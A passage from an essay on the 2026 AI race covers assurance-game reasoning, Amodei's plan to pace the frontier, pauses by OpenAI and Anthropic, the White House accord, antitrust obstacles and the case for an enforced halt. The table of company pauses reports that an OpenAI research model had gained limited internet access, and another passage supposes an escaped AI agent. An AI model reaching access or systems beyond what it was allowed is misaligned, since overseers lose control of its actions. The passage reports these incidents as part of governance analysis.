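Since then, more developers have said they would. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies signed an open letter saying that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, by Fist and Khan, reports that the count later passed 1,300 and that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted their support. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,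 wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In a post quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. Six days after Sloan's post, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

This is what we would expect in an assurance game, but most of it required little sacrifice. The letter asked the American government to help develop tools for a future slowdown, not to slow anything yet. Musk also supported a pause in 2023 and founded xAI within months. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, since it benefits if the others do.

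Karnofsky can also point to those who haven't agreed, including Chinese developers. The leading American companies now seem closer to an assurance game among themselves than they did in 2025, with some determined rivals behind them. If so, those rivals are a reason to keep racing only to the extent that they are close. On Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind. If the American leaders slowed down together, its developer would need at least that long to reach their present level, and longer if it depends on copying them.

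### Choosing for everyone like you

Some people think a developer should consider more than what its own decision causes. If its rivals reason much as it does, its decision to race is a sign that they will race too, so it should choose as if it were choosing for all of them.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose your rival slows with probability *a* if you slow and probability *b* if you race. Slowing is worth 6*a* to you, and racing is worth 8*b* + 2(1 − *b*), or 2 + 6*b*, so slowing is better if *a* − *b* is more than one third. On this view, it doesn't matter whether you influence your rival or the two of you think alike.

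Karnofsky considers this reasoning but sees "very little correlation" between his own choice to leave the race and other people's. That is plausible for a company whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated, but less so for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose founders all started from a fear of AI and decided to build it. Even if those three had stayed out, Google and others would have remained, so the argument also depends on how much a joint withdrawal would slow AI. Karnofsky guesses that the effect would be slight, which is probably an underestimate.

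Carlsmith accepts that the decision theory "can get complicated", but he thinks the safety researchers he knows at AI companies are right to work there, both because of the consequences and on decision-theoretic grounds. His intuition about them doesn't refute the general principle.

Someone could accept that people should act as they want similar people to act, approve of Carlsmith's job, and still think that founding Anthropic was a mistake. If every researcher who feared AI took a job making models safer, the world would have much more safety research, whereas if every founder who feared AI started a frontier company, it would have many more frontier companies.

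### What makes it safe to slow down

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield asked when AI companies would cooperate on safety. Askell, then at OpenAI, is now at Anthropic and is the first author of Claude's constitution. The three thought that many companies would like to be safer than competition allowed, and they identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

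| Condition | What it means for a slowdown | What might help in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | You expect your rivals to slow too | Inspectors inside each company |
| Shared upside | A joint slowdown is worth a lot to you | Good plans for using the extra time |
| Low exposure | You lose little if you slow alone | A comfortable lead |
| Low advantage | You gain little by racing while others slow | Legal limits and penalties |
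| Shared downside | A race is bad for you too | Evidence that the danger is real |

All five conditions appear in the payoff tables. In the assurance game, for instance, if slowing alone brought you 1 unit instead of 0, you would need to be only one-third confident that your rival would slow, instead of one-half. Several small changes like this could make a slowdown possible even if no single change would.

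A developer can improve most of these conditions without a formal agreement. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also urged people to correct harmful misconceptions about AI development. A company that exaggerates how close or reckless its rivals are gives everyone less reason to trust a slowdown.

### Amodei's plan

A binding joint slowdown would remove the inevitability premise, at least while it lasted, because a developer could no longer say that its rivals would go ahead. In September 2026, Amodei proposed reaching one in three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

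1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

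Amodei calls this pacing the frontier. It means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting model training or technical progress. He rejected a pause in 2023 because he thought safety researchers could learn too little from the models of that time. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face.

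Amodei may be right about what researchers could learn from the models of 2023, but governments could have used a pause for other things. In their July 2026 letter, the employees said the world still lacked the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, and people could have spent the previous three years building them.

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier development. The first three would mostly let regulators see what a company is doing. The last two would do more to reduce the advantage of racing because they would limit how fast a company could develop AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also wants any federal law mainly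 to set minimum requirements that states can add to.

He still rejects a halt because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects it to bring great benefits, and believes that people can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states is a good objection to halting alone, but a much weaker one to a halt that inspectors can verify in every country. The benefits are a reason to build powerful AI eventually, though people it might have cured would die during a delay. And even if people can build it safely, they may not know how yet.

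In June, Anthropic itself sounded more open to a pause. In an article quoted by Reece (2026) in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, it said the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development or stop it for a while. Scientific American reported that the company planned to bring governments, researchers and rivals together to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work. If a pause is infeasible now because nobody can verify one, that effort could make it feasible.

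### What the companies did alone

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their own work:

| Company | When | What it paused or delayed | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | To improve safety after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
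| Anthropic | November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | To improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic | 14 days after training each new frontier model | Use of that model for capabilities research | To test a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, so they are weak evidence of whether it would slow down before one. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay, and that it would extend the delay if needed. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Moving those employees may matter more than the six-week delay, which the AI Futures Project expects to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

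The 14-day wait is an experiment, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced both measures. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives little sign that investors will punish any company that slows down for a few weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If a company can give up that much time without obvious harm, it has less reason to say that it cannot pause briefly on its own.

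Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. On the day Amodei proposed them, Altman replied that it was "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In an assurance game, a careful developer should go first in this way, with a step that sacrifices little and makes its promises easier to check.

Critics doubt that these steps are enough. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them. He also points out that Amodei, despite his concern, did not delay Anthropic's sale of shares. An evaluator without legal power can still warn the public. That may be enough to hold a company to an agreement it wants to keep, but it would not stop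 a determined rival.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think copying it is worth a faster race. Other sceptics think companies exaggerate the danger. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, described them as jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American. Reece, a software developer, found it convenient for Anthropic to want its competitors to pause while it had billions of dollars coming in. A joint slowdown would benefit whoever was ahead when it started, but it would also benefit everyone else if the danger is real, so the companies' motives don't show whether it is a good idea.

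### The White House accord

President Trump at first rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September, he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

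It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

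These commitments cover how companies check their models, not how fast they develop them, so the accord doesn't directly weaken the inevitability premise. It could do so indirectly, because companies are more likely to accept a speed limit if they trust the people checking their rivals. xAI's inclusion is also useful, given its poor safety record, but none of the six signatories is Chinese.

The United States has so far taken a smaller step with China. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't slow AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but they did not agree to limit their nuclear missiles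 until 1972.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to improve products more slowly is an obvious target. So Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They did not object to the companies asking for regulation or, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), to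 any company slowing down on its own.

Part of their evidence is that the companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei on the same day. If a court accepted this as proof of an illegal agreement, companies would have to be careful about giving each other the reassurance that an assurance game requires.

The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies could use safety rules to keep out new ones. But if the leaders slowed down without restricting anyone else, newcomers would catch up more easily.

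Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned against accepting safety as an excuse for less competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because cheap work might be dangerous. Another expert thought the best solution was to regulate AI developers in advance.

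Antitrust law gives companies a fairly good reason not to negotiate a private slowdown, but it is a poor excuse for racing, because each company can still slow down by itself and campaign for a law that slows everyone.

### The case for an enforced halt

People who think superintelligence is likely to escape control want to halt its development rather than just pace it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a halt might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using existing AI that is safe.

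A halt is easier to verify than pacing, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a company has taken enough time over safety. A halt also doesn't rely on developers to recognise when their next model is too dangerous. Because it covers everyone, it could stop a determined rival that would ignore any voluntary promise.

The researchers acknowledge that better algorithms could weaken their scheme and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. Governments would also have to decide what to do about a country that refused, and whoever enforced the halt would gain a lot of power. Carlsmith points out that many proposed pauses are meant to give safety research more time. He would not "be betting the house" on a pause long enough that this research wouldn't need to succeed soon.

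The choice between pacing and a halt depends largely on how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and if he is right, pacing might be enough. If researchers need decades, a few months between models will achieve little. Since nobody knows, it makes sense to start with the measures that both plans need, such as tracking chips, giving inspectors access and agreeing on how to measure dangerous capabilities. By supporting these measures, a developer that rejects a halt today can still help make one possible. Mowshowitz and Amodei both support three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

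### Is there a duty to help end the race?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think the hiker may do this but owes the owner compensation. The excuse lasts only as long as the storm, and a hiker who ignored a rescue party to stay in the cabin would have no excuse.

A developer that builds dangerous AI only because others will is claiming that its work is necessary. It therefore has a duty to help end the conditions that make it necessary. At a minimum, it should not obstruct rules that would bind everyone, and it should say honestly which limits it would accept. It should also accept some limits that would make it lose its lead. Otherwise, it is asking for a slowdown only when that would help its business.

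Karnofsky's view of the race affects how a developer should carry out this duty but doesn't remove it. If the developer's rivals would slow down once they trusted each other, it should concentrate on reassuring them. If some of them want to race regardless, it should put more effort into helping governments stop them, because a developer that gives those rivals as its reason for building shares responsibility for dealing with them.

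Anthropic has done some of this. It adopted a waiting period before its rivals were required to, and it supports a legal limit several times as long. Outsiders could better judge how far its support goes if it said how it would respond to a stricter proposal, such as a one-year pause with inspections in the United States and China.

### When to drop out

A developer can stop training more capable models without closing down. It could keep selling the models it has and move its researchers to safety work. It would lose customers as its rivals improved, but it might keep much of its knowledge and influence for a year or so.

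A careful developer should certainly stop if its rivals verifiably commit to stopping. It may also have to stop alone. Suppose it comes to believe that its next system carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, just like everyone else's. It would then have no safer system to offer, and only its influence on rivals and governments could justify continuing. It would lose that justification too if rivals had stopped copying its safety measures and governments had stopped listening to its warnings.

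Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people could build AI safely. This condition is too narrow, because people might be able to build it safely after ten more years of research even if Anthropic can't do so next year. A better condition would be for Anthropic to stop if it no longer believed it could build its next model safely with the methods and time it has.

Dropping out might also warn others, though Karnofsky doubts they would take much notice while the evidence of danger was ambiguous. They would have more reason to notice if the company was in the lead and gave up a fortune by leaving than if it was already losing and had little to give up. A careful developer that wants to keep this option should therefore decide what would make it leave while it is still near the front.
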